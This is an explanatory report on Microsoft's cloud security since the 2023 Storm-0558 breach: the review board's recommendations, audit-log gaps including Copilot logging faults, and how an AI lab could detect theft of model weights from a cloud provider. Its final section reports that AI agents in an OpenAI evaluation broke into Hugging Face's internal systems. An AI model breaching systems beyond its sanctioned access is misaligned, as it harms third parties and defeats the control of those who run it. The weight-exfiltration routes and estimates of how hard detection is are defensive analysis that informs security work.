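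The instruction resembles one from 2002, when Microsoft's founder Bill Gates told staff to choose security over new features. The Board had quoted Gates's email and had concluded that the company had drifted away from it. It suggested that Microsoft consider putting feature development second until it had made substantial security improvements. *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*, a commentary on the technology site Thurrott, doubted Microsoft's claim to be running the largest security effort in history, because the company had not halted work on its main software as it had in 2002, but considered Microsoft sincere about improving.

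By April 2025 Microsoft had put the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months into this work. Rob Joyce, the NSA official on the Board, had already credited the company with "significant effort" to clear up old technical problems in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (Joyce, 2024).

The next table compares figures from Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) and *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), along with the summaries Microsoft published with them.

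| Measure | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives that have reached their target | None reported | 3 |
| Objectives nearing completion | 5 | 3 |
| Objectives with significant progress | 12 | 12 |
| Phishing-resistant sign-in, across users and devices | 99.6% | 99.97% |
| Isolation of credentials between environments | About 98% | 98.7% |
| Automated detections in use | More than 250 | More than 350 |

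Microsoft had 28 objectives in November 2025. If that total has not changed, ten were still short of "significant progress" in July 2026. The most impressive figure is for phishing-resistant sign-in, which has little bearing on a breach like this one because a forged token bypasses sign-in. Isolating credentials is more relevant because it makes it harder for an intruder in one part of Microsoft's network to reach another.

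Microsoft lists seven objectives for its identity systems, and four closely match the Board's controls: protecting and rotating signing keys, using standard libraries, checking tokens against stored records and dividing keys more finely. Microsoft's November 2025 summary reported that its standard library was checking more than 94% of tokens from Entra ID, its identity system for organisations. It also reported that about 95% of the machines that sign those tokens had moved to a more protected form of computing. Microsoft claimed only "high coverage for critical tokens" for checks against stored records, and gave no percentage for dividing keys more finely.

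The remaining 6% of tokens matter more than the percentage suggests, because in 2023 one important service with an incomplete check was enough to expose organisations' mail around the world. A customer would want to know which services still used other libraries and whether those libraries included the issuer check, but the summary does not identify them.

Microsoft measured all of these figures itself, and its progress pages mention no outside check. Microsoft also warns that its objectives may change, which makes successive reports harder to compare. Smith told Congress that Microsoft had invited CISA to its headquarters for a detailed technical briefing on how it was carrying out the recommendations. A briefing could help officials ask better questions, but it would not be an audit.

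### What became of the Board

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) dismissed all the Board's members in January 2025. SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* quotes the memo, in which the acting secretary, Benjamine Huffman, ended the memberships of several advisory committees, citing a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources". The dismissals ended the Board's investigation of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked campaign against US telephone and internet companies.

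The department could dismiss the Board's members with a memo because the Board rested on a 2021 executive order from President Biden, not on a law. DHS had drafted legislation to give it a firmer basis, *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), but the Board still had no law behind it when the members were dismissed.

In May 2025 four Democratic senators asked the department to re-establish the Board (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity*, 2025). Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, wanted a thorough review of its structure first. Hanson (2026), in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*, quotes his warning that the Board had "no accountability mechanism to prevent conflicts of interest". That complaint has some merit, because the Board's account of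 who took part in the Microsoft review has gaps. Published recusal rules would be one way to address it without abandoning the reviews.

The Board still had no members in late November 2026. Even with new members, it could investigate an incident only if the president, the homeland security secretary or CISA's director assigned it. Rosenzweig (2026), in *Quo iisti CSRB?*, pointed out that CISA had been without a leader since January 2025. Congress can still question a provider at a hearing, as it questioned Smith, but that hearing relied on the Board's months of technical work.

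Microsoft's email service failed around the world for most of a day that month, and Microsoft investigated its own failure. Hanson reports that the company attributed the outage to a defect in a July repair, a surge in traffic and an unrelated loss of nearly 14% of capacity. Microsoft said that no attack was involved. No federal body was available to test this explanation, though it may well be right. Even the old Board might not have taken the case, since none of its three completed reviews concerned an accidental outage.

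Congress has two proposals for a successor to the Review Board. In September 2026, Senator Ed Markey proposed an independent board with subpoena power to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and companies' oversight failures, according to *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026). In November, Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board within CISA. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) links that bill to the recent run of outages.

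Markey's bill would address the old Board's lack of legal powers more directly, and a board outside CISA would be less likely to judge its own parent agency. The Luttrell and Torres bill has support from both parties. Both bills were in committee in late November, and either will have to be reintroduced if Congress has not passed it by 3 January 2027.

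## Logs that tenants now get, and failures they still miss

Several of the Board's 25 recommendations would help customers detect a provider's failure themselves, or at least preserve better evidence for investigators. Microsoft had promised one of them, free security logs, before the Board began its review. With those logs, most of the 2023 victims could have found out far more at the time. But much of what has since gone wrong in Microsoft's cloud would not have shown up in them.

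### What the Board asked for

The Cyber Safety Review Board objected to providers selling detailed logs as a paid extra. It wanted every cloud service to include security logs, though it accepted that many customers would still need other tools to analyse them. It also proposed that a task force led by CISA define a minimum standard under which any access to a customer's business data, including access by the provider, would produce a record. The customer could read the record for free, and the provider would keep it for at least six months by default. FedRAMP would require similar logs from companies that sell cloud services to the government.

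The Board also wanted providers to log every access to their signing keys and to the systems that hold them, and to search those logs continuously for intruders and dishonest insiders. Providers should keep the logs while a key is in active use and for at least two years after it expires, and keep some kinds for ten years or more.

How long the two-year rule would have protected logs for the 2016 consumer key depends on what counts as expiry. The key's certificate expired on 4 April 2021. A provider counting from that date could have deleted the logs in April 2023, about twelve weeks before Microsoft discovered the theft. But Microsoft's services kept accepting the key until June 2023, and a provider that counted this as active use would have kept the logs until mid-2025. The later date fits the Board's purpose better, but Microsoft called the key "inactive", so a provider could plausibly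 have chosen the earlier one.

The Board asked providers to tell customers both what they know and what they don't know about an incident, and to correct mistakes promptly. It also asked them to report suspected attacks by foreign states to the US government, even if no law requires it, and to list all their vulnerabilities in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public catalogue that gives each known flaw a number. Customers use CVE numbers mainly to decide which software to patch. Providers fix cloud flaws themselves, so customers usually have nothing to install, but the Board thought a full list would help customers judge a provider's security.

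| What the Board asked for | Who would have to act | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Security logs at no extra charge | Providers | Microsoft has done this for many events but charges for longer retention. |
| Records of all access to customer data, including the provider's own | Providers and CISA | No common standard established. The Defense Department has required records of some provider access since September 2025. |
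| Six months' default retention | Providers and CISA | Microsoft keeps standard audit records for 180 days. |
| Forensic logs kept for two years beyond a key's life | Providers | Not established |
| Yearly checks by CISA, with published results | CISA | Not established |
| Free access logs as a condition of FedRAMP approval | FedRAMP | Not established |
| Public identifiers for all cloud flaws | Providers | Microsoft assigns them to some. |

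"Not established" in the table means that the recommendation may or may not have taken effect. Microsoft told Congress in 2024 that it was acting on every recommendation that applied to it, which would include the one on forensic logs. Customers could not confirm this, because only the provider can search the systems that hold those logs. The yearly checks by CISA would have given customers some outside evidence, especially since the Board wanted CISA to name any company that refused to answer.

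### What Microsoft changed

On 19 July 2023, eight days after it disclosed the breach, Microsoft announced that it would move detailed records of email access into its standard audit product. In Microsoft's *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility*, CISA's director, Jen Easterly, said CISA and Microsoft had been working together for over a year. The breach may have hastened the decision, but CISA had been asking for better logs before anyone knew of the breach.

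In October Microsoft listed 30 events that it would move from the premium licence to the standard one:

| Service | Number of events | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange | 3 | Access to mail (MailItemsAccessed), sent messages and searches of a mailbox |
| SharePoint | 1 | Searches of an organisation's sites |
| Teams, for chat and meetings | 15 | Who joined a meeting, who retrieved a chat, and similar actions |
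| Stream, for video | 5 | Viewing videos and extracting transcripts |
| Viva Engage, an internal social network | 6 | Reading and posting messages, and failed attempts to open files or groups |

The company also began doubling the default retention of standard audit records that month, from 90 days to 180.

The most useful log events arrived last. Microsoft released the 11 events for Stream and Viva Engage in November 2023, but the other 19, including MailItemsAccessed, were still in public preview in May 2024, ten months after the announcement. Redmondmag's *Microsoft Purview Audit Standard Perks May Not Arrive Until 2024* (2023) had warned customers of the wait.

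Federal agencies got the logs sooner. Microsoft piloted them with a group of agencies for about six months. From February 2024, according to CISA's announcement at the time, it offered them to every civilian agency that used its audit product, regardless of licence. The worldwide rollout ended in June 2024, according to CISA's *Microsoft Expanded Cloud Logs Implementation Playbook* (2025).

Tenants entitled to the logs did not always receive them. In May 2024 a Microsoft employee posting as arishojaswi (2024) explained in *Increased security visibility through new Standard Logs in Microsoft Purview Audit* that administrators had to run a command for every standard user's mailbox before the new mail records would reach the audit log. Mailboxes with customised audit settings needed a further change.

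By January 2025 Microsoft had told CISA that it had switched on all but two of the logs for customers with E3, G3, E5 and G5 licences. Its Business plans included the audit product, but Microsoft had not yet carried out its plan to switch it on by default. Customers on those plans, who were the least likely to have a security team, therefore had to turn it on themselves.

CISA first wrote its guide for federal agencies, in February 2024, and the State and Commerce departments contributed to the public version. The guide explains how to check that records are arriving and how to feed them into monitoring software, and it works through examples, such as searching for an intruder's unusual access to mail. CISA warns that intruders often disable logging, so an investigator should check whether anyone has altered the settings. The guide does not suggest thresholds for alerts, because these depend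 on the organisation. A tenant that now gets MailItemsAccessed for free still has to work out what normal access looks like, as the State Department did.

According to CISA's guide, Microsoft identified the victims in 2023 by searching MailItemsAccessed events for unexpected application IDs, much as the State Department's alert had. This is hard to reconcile with what the Commerce Department learned, that Microsoft did not collect these events for customers without the premium licence. Perhaps Microsoft's internal logs held the same fields in another form. If so, Microsoft could have noticed the unexpected application in many customers' mailboxes before a customer did.

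### What still costs extra

The main thing Microsoft still sells is time. The standard retention was still 180 days in the Microsoft documentation of May 2026.

| Feature | Standard | Premium |
|---|---|---|
| Records of access to mail | Included | Included, with the sensitivity label of the item |
| Default retention | 180 days | One year for Exchange, SharePoint, OneDrive and Entra ID; 180 days for the rest |
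| Longest retention | 180 days | Ten years, with a further add-on |
| Bulk download of records | Included | Included, with more bandwidth |

180 days of records would have been enough for an intrusion like Storm-0558's, since the earliest known access came about a month before the State Department's alerts. But suppose a ministry learns on 1 December that an intruder has been reading its mail since 1 March. Its standard records go back only to 4 June, so it cannot tell what the intruder read in the first three months. The ministry could have copied the records to its own storage as they arrived, but it would have had to pay for that storage and set up the transfer beforehand.

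The longer retention also requires an E5 licence or an equivalent add-on for the user whose activity generates the record, according to Microsoft's training material. A ministry that bought E5 for the minister and E3 for everyone else would keep records of the minister's mail for a year but lose those of the assistants' mail after 180 days. That saving could be a mistake, because in 2023 the State Department found the intruder in the mailboxes of people supporting the Secretary of State's trip.

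Even so, the free logs close the largest gap the 2023 victims faced. With them, the Commerce Department could have determined for itself when the intruders first accessed its mail, and Volexity would have had records of its client's account to examine. Both could have seen which messages were at risk, though not that someone had stolen a Microsoft key.

### When the record is missing

An audit log is useful only if the provider writes the records. Between 2 and 19 September 2024, Microsoft failed to do so consistently for several cloud services. In a notice to customers seen by Business Insider, it blamed a bug that disrupted uploads from one of its monitoring agents, the programs that send log data to its internal platform. According to Heimdal Security's summary of Microsoft's preliminary review, the company had exposed the bug while fixing a different fault in its log collection.

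Microsoft noticed the problem on 5 September and began restarting the agents periodically, according to Petri's *Microsoft Loses Over Two Weeks of Security Logs for Cloud Services*. The restarts made the logs more complete but could delay them. SC Media's *Microsoft customer security logs misplaced due to vulnerability* puts the end of the disruption in early October, perhaps because some services took longer to recover. Microsoft said that no security breach was involved and that it had contacted every affected customer.

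The losses included sign-in records from Entra ID, Microsoft's identity system for organisations, and alerts from Sentinel, its security monitoring product. Cybersecurity Dive also lists Purview, the product family that includes the mail audit log, but Heimdal Security does not, so it is unclear whether Microsoft lost any records of access to mail.

Missing sign-in records would especially hinder an investigation of token forgery, because a search for mail access without a matching sign-in would also return every genuine user whose record Microsoft had lost.

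A tenant might also mistake a gap in its logs for two weeks of low activity. An analyst would probably notice if nearly all the sign-in records vanished, but could mistake a loss of a few per cent for ordinary variation. The tenants learned of the gaps from Microsoft.

The missing records of activity by Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, had a different cause. When Copilot opens a file to answer a question, the audit log should show that it did so on the user's behalf. In July 2025 Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security company Pistachio, found that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without logging that it had opened it. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, he writes that he found the fault by chance while testing a product that relied on the log. He then found that a user could trigger it deliberately by wording a request in a certain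 way.

An employee who planned to join a competitor could have read the company's files through Copilot without appearing in the log. The fault could also occur in ordinary use, so an organisation's log might have been incomplete even if none of its employees were dishonest. Microsoft finished fixing the fault in August. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury, of the security company Zenity, had disclosed the same problem a year earlier. Pistachio has an interest in the subject because it sells monitoring tools, but heise online's *AI assistant* also reported the gap.

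Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes a similar case in the Microsoft tool that customers use to build AI agents. Microsoft's documentation listed certain administrative changes as logged by default. In August 2025 Datadog's researchers made those changes to a test agent, waited a day and found that four types had left no record. Someone with permission to edit an agent could have removed its sign-in requirement, turned off its conversation log, shared it and published the new version without the customer's security team seeing any of these changes.

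Datadog reported the problem in early September, and by October all four types of change were appearing in the log. In November two of them were missing again. After Microsoft worked on a further repair, one of the two appeared only some of the time. In March 2026 Microsoft told Datadog that its engineers could not reproduce the fault, but Datadog reported that both were still being logged unreliably.

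People found both Copilot gaps by performing an action and then looking for it in the log. Any tenant can check the events it already receives in this way, without the provider's help or a premium licence. Datadog's experience suggests repeating the test, since a record that appeared in October might be gone in November. However, a tenant can test only actions it can perform itself, so it could not have tested whether the log would show a forged token or a Microsoft engineer reading its mail.

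### Access from another tenant

The Entra ID flaw of 2025 is the closest parallel to the forgery of 2023. Mollema (2025) describes in *One Token to rule them all* how he found it that July while preparing conference talks. Microsoft's services use special internal tokens when they act for a user in another service. An old interface to Entra ID accepted these tokens without properly checking which tenant they came from. Someone with a token from their own tenant could have acted as any user, including an administrator, in almost any other tenant. Mollema thought the separate clouds that Microsoft runs for some governments probably could not be reached from outside.

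An attacker needed a stolen key to exploit the missing check of 2023, but would not have needed one to exploit the 2025 flaw. Microsoft fixed the 2025 flaw within three days of Mollema's report and later blocked customers' applications from obtaining these tokens for that interface.

Microsoft's systems did not log the issuing of these tokens, and the old interface did not log reads, so an intruder could have copied a tenant's list of users, its security settings and some of the keys that unlock its encrypted laptops without leaving a record for the victim. Changes to the tenant usually left a record, but under a real administrator's name. Mollema and two other researchers noticed that these records combined the administrator's identity with the display name of a Microsoft service such as Exchange, and Mollema published a search for that mismatch.

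The mismatch resembles the unfamiliar application ID that exposed Storm-0558. In both cases the record shows a legitimate user's name alongside software that does not fit. But nobody would have known to look for the mismatch before Mollema described it, and it would not have exposed an intruder who only read data. The newly free mail logs might have recorded the intruder later entering someone's mailbox, but not copying the directory.

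Microsoft found no sign in its internal records that anyone had abused the flaw, according to Mollema. That is reassuring because Microsoft could search records that customers lacked. But tenants cannot repeat the search, and Microsoft has not published enough about those records to show how much evidence an intruder would have left by reading data.

### Access by the provider's own staff

The Board had asked for records of the provider's own access to customers' data. In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had for nearly a decade used engineers in China to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems, which gave the department a strong reason to want such records. The department required people handling its sensitive data to be US citizens, US nationals or permanent residents, so Microsoft paired the engineers with "digital escorts", US citizens with security clearances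 who entered commands for them.

An engineer described a task and sent the commands to the escort, who pasted them into the government system. One contractor's team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of these sessions a month with engineers in China. The contractor advertised the job with pay from $18 an hour and listed technical skills as desirable but not essential. A current escort told ProPublica that they trusted the engineers but could not tell whether a command was malicious. Microsoft replied that its global staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems, and that it also reviewed requests internally through a process it calls Lockbox.

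This practice was risky, but ProPublica did not report that any engineer had misused it. Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president who helped develop the system, said that audit logs could alert Microsoft or the government to problems. But a log that records only which account ran a command would identify the escort, not the engineer who wrote the command. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who also worked on the system, said that an escort would have no idea if a script with a harmless name did something malicious. An analyst who saw only the script's name in a log would not know either.

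Later the same month, ProPublica reported that Microsoft had also used China-based staff to support parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments. A China-linked group had taken the Commerce secretary's email two years earlier. The Board did not mention the escorts in its report on that breach, and no evidence connects them to the breach.

The Defense Department changed its rules in September 2025. Providers must now keep logs that identify the escort, the person under escort and that person's country of origin, and that record the commands they ran and the settings they changed. Escorts must understand the technology they supervise, and staff in China may not take part, according to ProPublica. These rules give one important customer nearly what the Board recommended. But they cover maintenance of the Pentagon's systems and give ministries and companies elsewhere no right to similar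 records.

In December 2025 Congress went further and passed a law barring anyone in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea from direct or indirect access to the department's cloud systems. The law also requires yearly briefings to Congress on how well the controls work. The Pentagon had also ordered an investigation and an outside audit of the escort programme, but did not answer when ProPublica asked about their status in December. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Project Announcement* (2026) opened a separate audit in March 2026, as the new law required.

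### What customers were told

Microsoft maintained that it had disclosed the escorts to the government. In August 2025 ProPublica obtained the 125-page security plan that the company had submitted that February. In several paragraphs, Microsoft explained that screened operators would escort "non-screened personnel", but it did not mention China or foreign engineers. The Pentagon's IT agency accepted the plan. John Sherman, a former Pentagon chief information officer, said that officials had not asked "the perfect question". His remark is partly fair to Microsoft, but an official could hardly have guessed from the plan's wording that engineers in China were doing the work.

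| Case | Who found it | Would a tenant's log have shown it? | What customers were told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost logs, 2024 | Microsoft | Only as a gap | Microsoft said it had contacted all affected customers. |
| Entra ID flaw, 2025 | Mollema | Changes, usually. Reads through the old interface, no. | Microsoft published a notice seven weeks after the repair. |
| Copilot, 2025 | Bargury, then Korman | No | Microsoft told Korman that it did not plan to inform them. |
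| Copilot Studio, 2025–26 | Datadog | No, for four types of change | Datadog published its findings. |
| China-based engineers, 2025 | ProPublica | Not established | Microsoft described the escorts to the Pentagon without mentioning China. |

Outsiders exposed four of the five problems, just as the State Department exposed the intrusion in 2023. That proportion overstates how often Microsoft misses its own failures, because flaws that its staff quietly fix may never become public. Still, the four cases show that customers benefit from the work of researchers and reporters who have no duty to look for such problems.

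Microsoft followed the Board's advice on CVE numbers for the Entra ID flaw but not for the Copilot gap. The Entra ID flaw received a number in September 2025 even though customers had nothing to repair, which is what the Board wanted. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* rates it at the maximum severity of 10 and marks it as a flaw in a service that only the provider hosts. Microsoft first told Korman that the Copilot gap had no number because it assigned them only when customers needed to act. When he pointed out that this was not its published policy, Microsoft explained that it had rated the flaw "important" and not "critical".

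Severity is a poor guide to whether a flaw in the log itself should be catalogued, though a threshold has some merit, because listing every small repair to a cloud service might bury the serious ones. Microsoft's repair made Copilot's records complete only from then on, so a hospital that relies on its log to show who opened patients' files would need to know that the log might be incomplete before 18 August 2025. Microsoft had warned customers about the log gaps of September 2024, so it evidently accepted then that they should know about an incomplete log.

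A CVE notice can also leave out what a customer most needs to know. Microsoft wrote in its notice on the Entra ID flaw that customers did not have to do anything to resolve it. SecurityWeek argued that this statement disguised a much greater threat. The statement was true of the repair, but the notice did not explain how to check for past intruders. Customers learned that from Mollema's article two weeks later.

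Federal reviewers have also had trouble getting information from Microsoft. In March 2026 ProPublica reported that FedRAMP had approved GCC High, a Microsoft cloud for sensitive government data, despite years of concern about its security. In late 2024 the programme's reviewers had complained that they lacked the detailed documentation they needed to assess the system with confidence. FedRAMP also relies on outside assessors, whom the provider chooses and pays. If the government's reviewers could not assess the system with confidence, an ordinary customer has little chance of doing so from an audit log.

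All five cases concern Microsoft, so they cannot show whether its competitors' logs are more complete. The Board found that other providers also lacked access logs for some kinds of critical business data. ProPublica asked Amazon, Google and Oracle whether they used digital escorts. Amazon and Google declined to comment on the record, and Oracle did not reply.

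## Which provider failures an AI lab would notice

An AI lab that rents its computers has to keep its model weights on a provider's machines. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them has the model. A provider-side failure like the one in the Storm-0558 breach could let an intruder copy them. The lab's chances of noticing depend on how the intruder reaches the files. If the intruder goes through the ordinary storage service, the chances also depend on whether the lab has turned on a log that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all leave off by default.

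### Which labs rent their computers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls Amazon its primary cloud provider and training partner. Their expanded agreement covers five gigawatts of computing, measured by the electricity it needs. That makes Anthropic one of the largest users of AI computing in the world, according to Converge Digest (2026). In June 2026, Converge Digest also listed Google's and Nvidia's chips, smaller specialist cloud companies and dedicated AI data centres among Anthropic's sources of computing.

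OpenAI used only Microsoft's cloud from 2019 to 2023, under a contract that required it to train and run its models there. It has since made major deals with Amazon, Oracle, CoreWeave and Google, according to Built In's *OpenAI Is Building Its Own Global AI Infrastructure*. One reason was a shortage of processors, which forced OpenAI to stagger the release of its GPT-4.5 model in February 2025. In 2025 OpenAI named Oracle, SoftBank and CoreWeave as data centre partners in Stargate, its infrastructure programme, and said Microsoft would continue to provide cloud services. By March 2026 OpenAI was expanding its use of several clouds for training and running models, according to Data Center Frontier's *OpenAI and the Rise of the Multi-Cloud AI Factory* (2026).

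Google, by contrast, develops its Gemini models in its own data centres. Its AI researchers still depend on the teams that run the cloud, but because they work for the same company, they can presumably get records that outside customers can't.

Using several providers protects a lab against shortages and outages, but each additional provider that holds its model weights is another whose failure could expose them. Suppose each provider has a 1% chance per year of a failure that would let an intruder copy a customer's weights, and these failures are independent. A lab with copies at five providers would then face a yearly risk of 1 − 0.99^5, or about 4.9%. The real probabilities are unknown. A lab doesn't have to put every model in every cloud it rents, and it can sell a model through a provider's marketplace while running it elsewhere.

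### Four routes to the weights

A hypothetical lab keeps its newest model in a provider's storage service as 200 files of 5 gigabytes each, one terabyte in all. Every morning, 2,000 rented servers load the files through an account called "loader". An intruder might exploit a failure at the provider in four ways.

| Route | Record the lab might receive | What the record would leave out |
|---|---|---|
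| Forged identity at the normal storage interface | Each file read, if the lab has switched on that log | That the identity was forged |
| Misuse of the provider's staff access | Depends on the provider | Possibly who gave the commands, and why |
| Misuse of the key service | Requests to unlock a key, if the lab collects them | Any use of a key outside the service |
| Access beneath the virtual machine, or to the provider's storage copies | Probably none | |

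The forged identity is the closest parallel to the 2023 breach. The intruder would present a credential in loader's name, and the storage service would wrongly accept it. Amazon and Oracle use separate keys for each customer, which would limit what one stolen key could open. But an intruder exploiting a faulty check, like the Entra ID flaw of 2025, would not need a stolen key.

The storage service would still have to deliver the files, and it could record each read, just as Exchange Online recorded each opened message. The record would show the loader's name, so an analyst would need another clue to spot the intruder, such as an unfamiliar network address or program. An intruder could make the address stand out less by renting a server from the same provider in the same region, as Storm-0558 sometimes did by using servers near its targets.

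Microsoft's list of possibilities in 2023 included an intruder forging signatures through a weakness in the cryptography itself. An intruder who did this would not steal a key, so even the provider would have no theft to log.

Misuse of staff access would be harder for the lab to see. A provider's engineers sometimes need access to customers' systems to repair them, and a dishonest employee, or an intruder using an employee's account, could use that access to copy files. The Cyber Safety Review Board wanted customers to receive a record of such access, but there is no public evidence that the providers have agreed on a standard for these records.

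Two of Google Cloud's storage logs would seem to miss a Google engineer who read a customer's file with an internal tool. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage*, one log covers file reads by users. Another covers actions by Google's own systems, but only those that modify something. A provider may offer customers a separate log for staff access, so a lab has to ask what that log covers and who decides what goes into it.

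Even a complete list of staff accounts might not identify the person responsible, because one person may enter commands for another, as Microsoft's digital escorts did for other engineers.

The third route is through the provider's key service. Cloud storage typically encrypts files. A common design encrypts each file with its own data key, then encrypts the data key with a master key that stays in the key service. When loader requests a file, the storage service sends the encrypted data key to the key service, which decrypts it. The key service can log the time of that request, which master key was used and which identity made the request.

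An intruder who sends such requests in the lab's name may therefore leave a record, though it could look like all the others. The number of requests is also a poor guide to how much someone read, because software can reuse an unlocked data key. An intruder who had stolen the master key could unlock data keys on another computer, and the key service would record nothing, just as Microsoft's identity system recorded no sign-in for a forged token. The intruder would still need a copy of the encrypted files. Storm-0558 did not face that obstacle, because its stolen key was enough to get readable messages from the mail service.

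The last route avoids the lab's software. A rented server is usually a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on the provider's physical one. To use a model, the server has to load the weights into memory, normally in readable form. Someone who controls the physical machine, or the software that runs the virtual one, could copy that memory from outside. The lab's security tools run inside the virtual machine and would carry on as usual while the memory was copied.

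Storage has a similar weak point. Providers keep several copies of customers' files in case a disk fails, and an intruder who took a copy directly from the provider's disks would bypass the interface that logs file reads. An encrypted copy would be useless without the data keys, so the intruder would also have to misuse the key service or find the unencrypted model weights in memory.

The lab would almost certainly depend on the provider to notice an attack by this last route, beneath the virtual machine. Such an attack probably requires much deeper access than a forged identity does, so it may also be much rarer. But a customer would have difficulty confirming that, because its logs would look the same whether or not an attack had happened.

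### Logs of file reads

The three largest providers can all record individual file reads, but each leaves it to the customer to switch the recording on.

| Provider | Record of file reads | On by default? | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | CloudTrail data events | No | $0.10 per 100,000 events delivered to storage |
| Google | Data Access audit logs | No | $0.50 per gibibyte (about 1.07 gigabytes) of logs, including up to 30 days' storage |
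| Microsoft | StorageRead resource logs | No | Charged when exported |

Amazon's default log records management events, which are changes such as creating or deleting a storage area. AWS's *WKLD.07* warns that these events do not include reads of individual files, and advises customers to record data events for any storage that holds sensitive or business-critical data. AWS's *Logging data events* says that customers pay extra to record data events.

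AWS says customers can search the past 90 days of management events for free. Data events do not appear in that history, even if the customer has paid to record them elsewhere, according to another AWS page. A lab that discovered a theft and looked only at the free history might therefore find no record of anyone creating, changing or deleting anything that week.

Google and Microsoft divide their logs the same way. Google's customers cannot turn off the log of administrative changes, but they have to turn on the log of reads. Microsoft logs administrative activity automatically, but it does not collect resource logs until the customer creates a setting that sends them somewhere. File reads are in a category of resource log called StorageRead, which Microsoft lists as costing money to export.

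The cost of the records depends on how the lab's servers read the files. If each of the 2,000 servers in the example reads all 200 files once a day, with one request per file, they make 12 million requests in a 30-day month. Amazon would charge $12 to deliver those records. But software often fetches a large file in pieces. With 8-megabyte pieces, each server would make 125,000 requests a day. The fleet would make 7.5 billion a month, and delivering those records would cost $7,500. Storing and analysing the records would cost extra.

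Google Cloud's *Manage Data Access audit log costs* gives a comparable example, in which a customer whose database handles 5,000 requests per second generates about 13 billion records a month and pays about $6,085 for Google to take them in. Google doesn't charge extra for the first 30 days of storage. Records of file reads might differ in size from these database records, but the example suggests a similar order of cost.

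A lab that rents gigawatts of computing could easily afford either bill, and so could a start-up with ten servers, whose reads in 8-megabyte pieces would cost about $38 a month at Amazon. The labs are better off here than the 2023 victims, who needed a premium licence for the crucial mail log. But both kinds of customer have to arrange the log before the intrusion. A lab that switches it on afterwards has, like the Commerce Department, a record that starts too late.

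Google's log does not cover files that a customer has made public. Secret weights should never be among them, but someone could expose them by mistake. If a signed-in user downloads a file through a browser outside Google's management site, the log records the download but omits the user's email address and network address, so the lab would not know who read the file or from where. Google suggests a different kind of log for these cases.

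A thief's reads would also be hard to find among billions of genuine ones. In the example, the servers make 250 million reads a day in 8-megabyte pieces. A thief who copied the model once would add 125,000, or 0.05%. For another $0.03 per 100,000 events, Amazon sells five-minute summaries of data events, which show how often someone used the storage. If the thief needed just over two hours, each summary would contain about 4,700 extra reads. That increase would be obvious at 3 a.m., with all the servers idle and the usual count at zero, but during the morning load it would be hard to notice among millions of other reads, and only an unfamiliar address or program might reveal it.

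### How fast a terabyte can leave

One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. A connection that carries one gigabit, or a billion bits, per second could transfer it in 8,000 seconds, about 2.2 hours.

Microsoft took ten days, from 16 to 26 June 2023, to recognise that Storm-0558 was forging tokens. In that time, the same connection could carry 108 copies of the model. This number is illustrative, since models and connections vary greatly, and investigating a theft of weights might take more or less time than the email investigation did.

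| Speed of the connection | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

Even at 10 megabits per second, slower than many home connections, a thief could finish the transfer in under ten days. The State Department may have noticed its intruder within two or three days, which would be soon enough to interrupt the slow transfers in the table but not those that take a day or less.

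The comparison with Microsoft is somewhat unfair, because Microsoft took those ten days to find the cause, and a lab can block a transfer before it knows how the intruder got in. If an automatic alarm cut off access to the stored files after ten minutes, a thief with a one-gigabit connection would have 75 gigabytes, or 7.5% of the model. That fraction might reveal something about the model's design but would probably not work as a model.

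Blocking access to the stored weights might also be less disruptive than suspending an official's mailbox. Servers that had already loaded the weights could keep answering users' questions, though the lab could not start new servers. Blocking access would not stop a thief who was copying the weights from a server's memory.

An alarm of this kind requires a log that arrives within minutes. Microsoft publishes the expected delay before each type of log data is available, and the delay varies by source. A lab could check that figure by reading one of its own files and timing how long the record takes to appear. A record that arrived after three hours could help an investigation but would be too late to stop a transfer that took 2.2 hours.

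### What Hugging Face's customers could check

After an intruder breaks into a provider's systems, customers have to find out whether their files were taken. Some customers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, faced this question in July 2026, when AI agents from an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face's internal systems.

Hugging Face told customers in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by its services. The company had found no evidence of tampering with public models. It was still assessing whether customers' or partners' data had been affected, and promised to contact anyone affected. Four days later it was still investigating whether that data had been affected, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

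Hugging Face recommended that customers replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. Replacing a token protects against a thief who has copied it. Reviewing activity could reveal that someone had used the token, but it might not reveal an intruder who had used the company's credentials to read files from inside Hugging Face's systems. A small lab that stored the weights of an unreleased model there could have found no suspicious activity on its account and still have had to wait for Hugging Face to say whether an intruder had read the weights.

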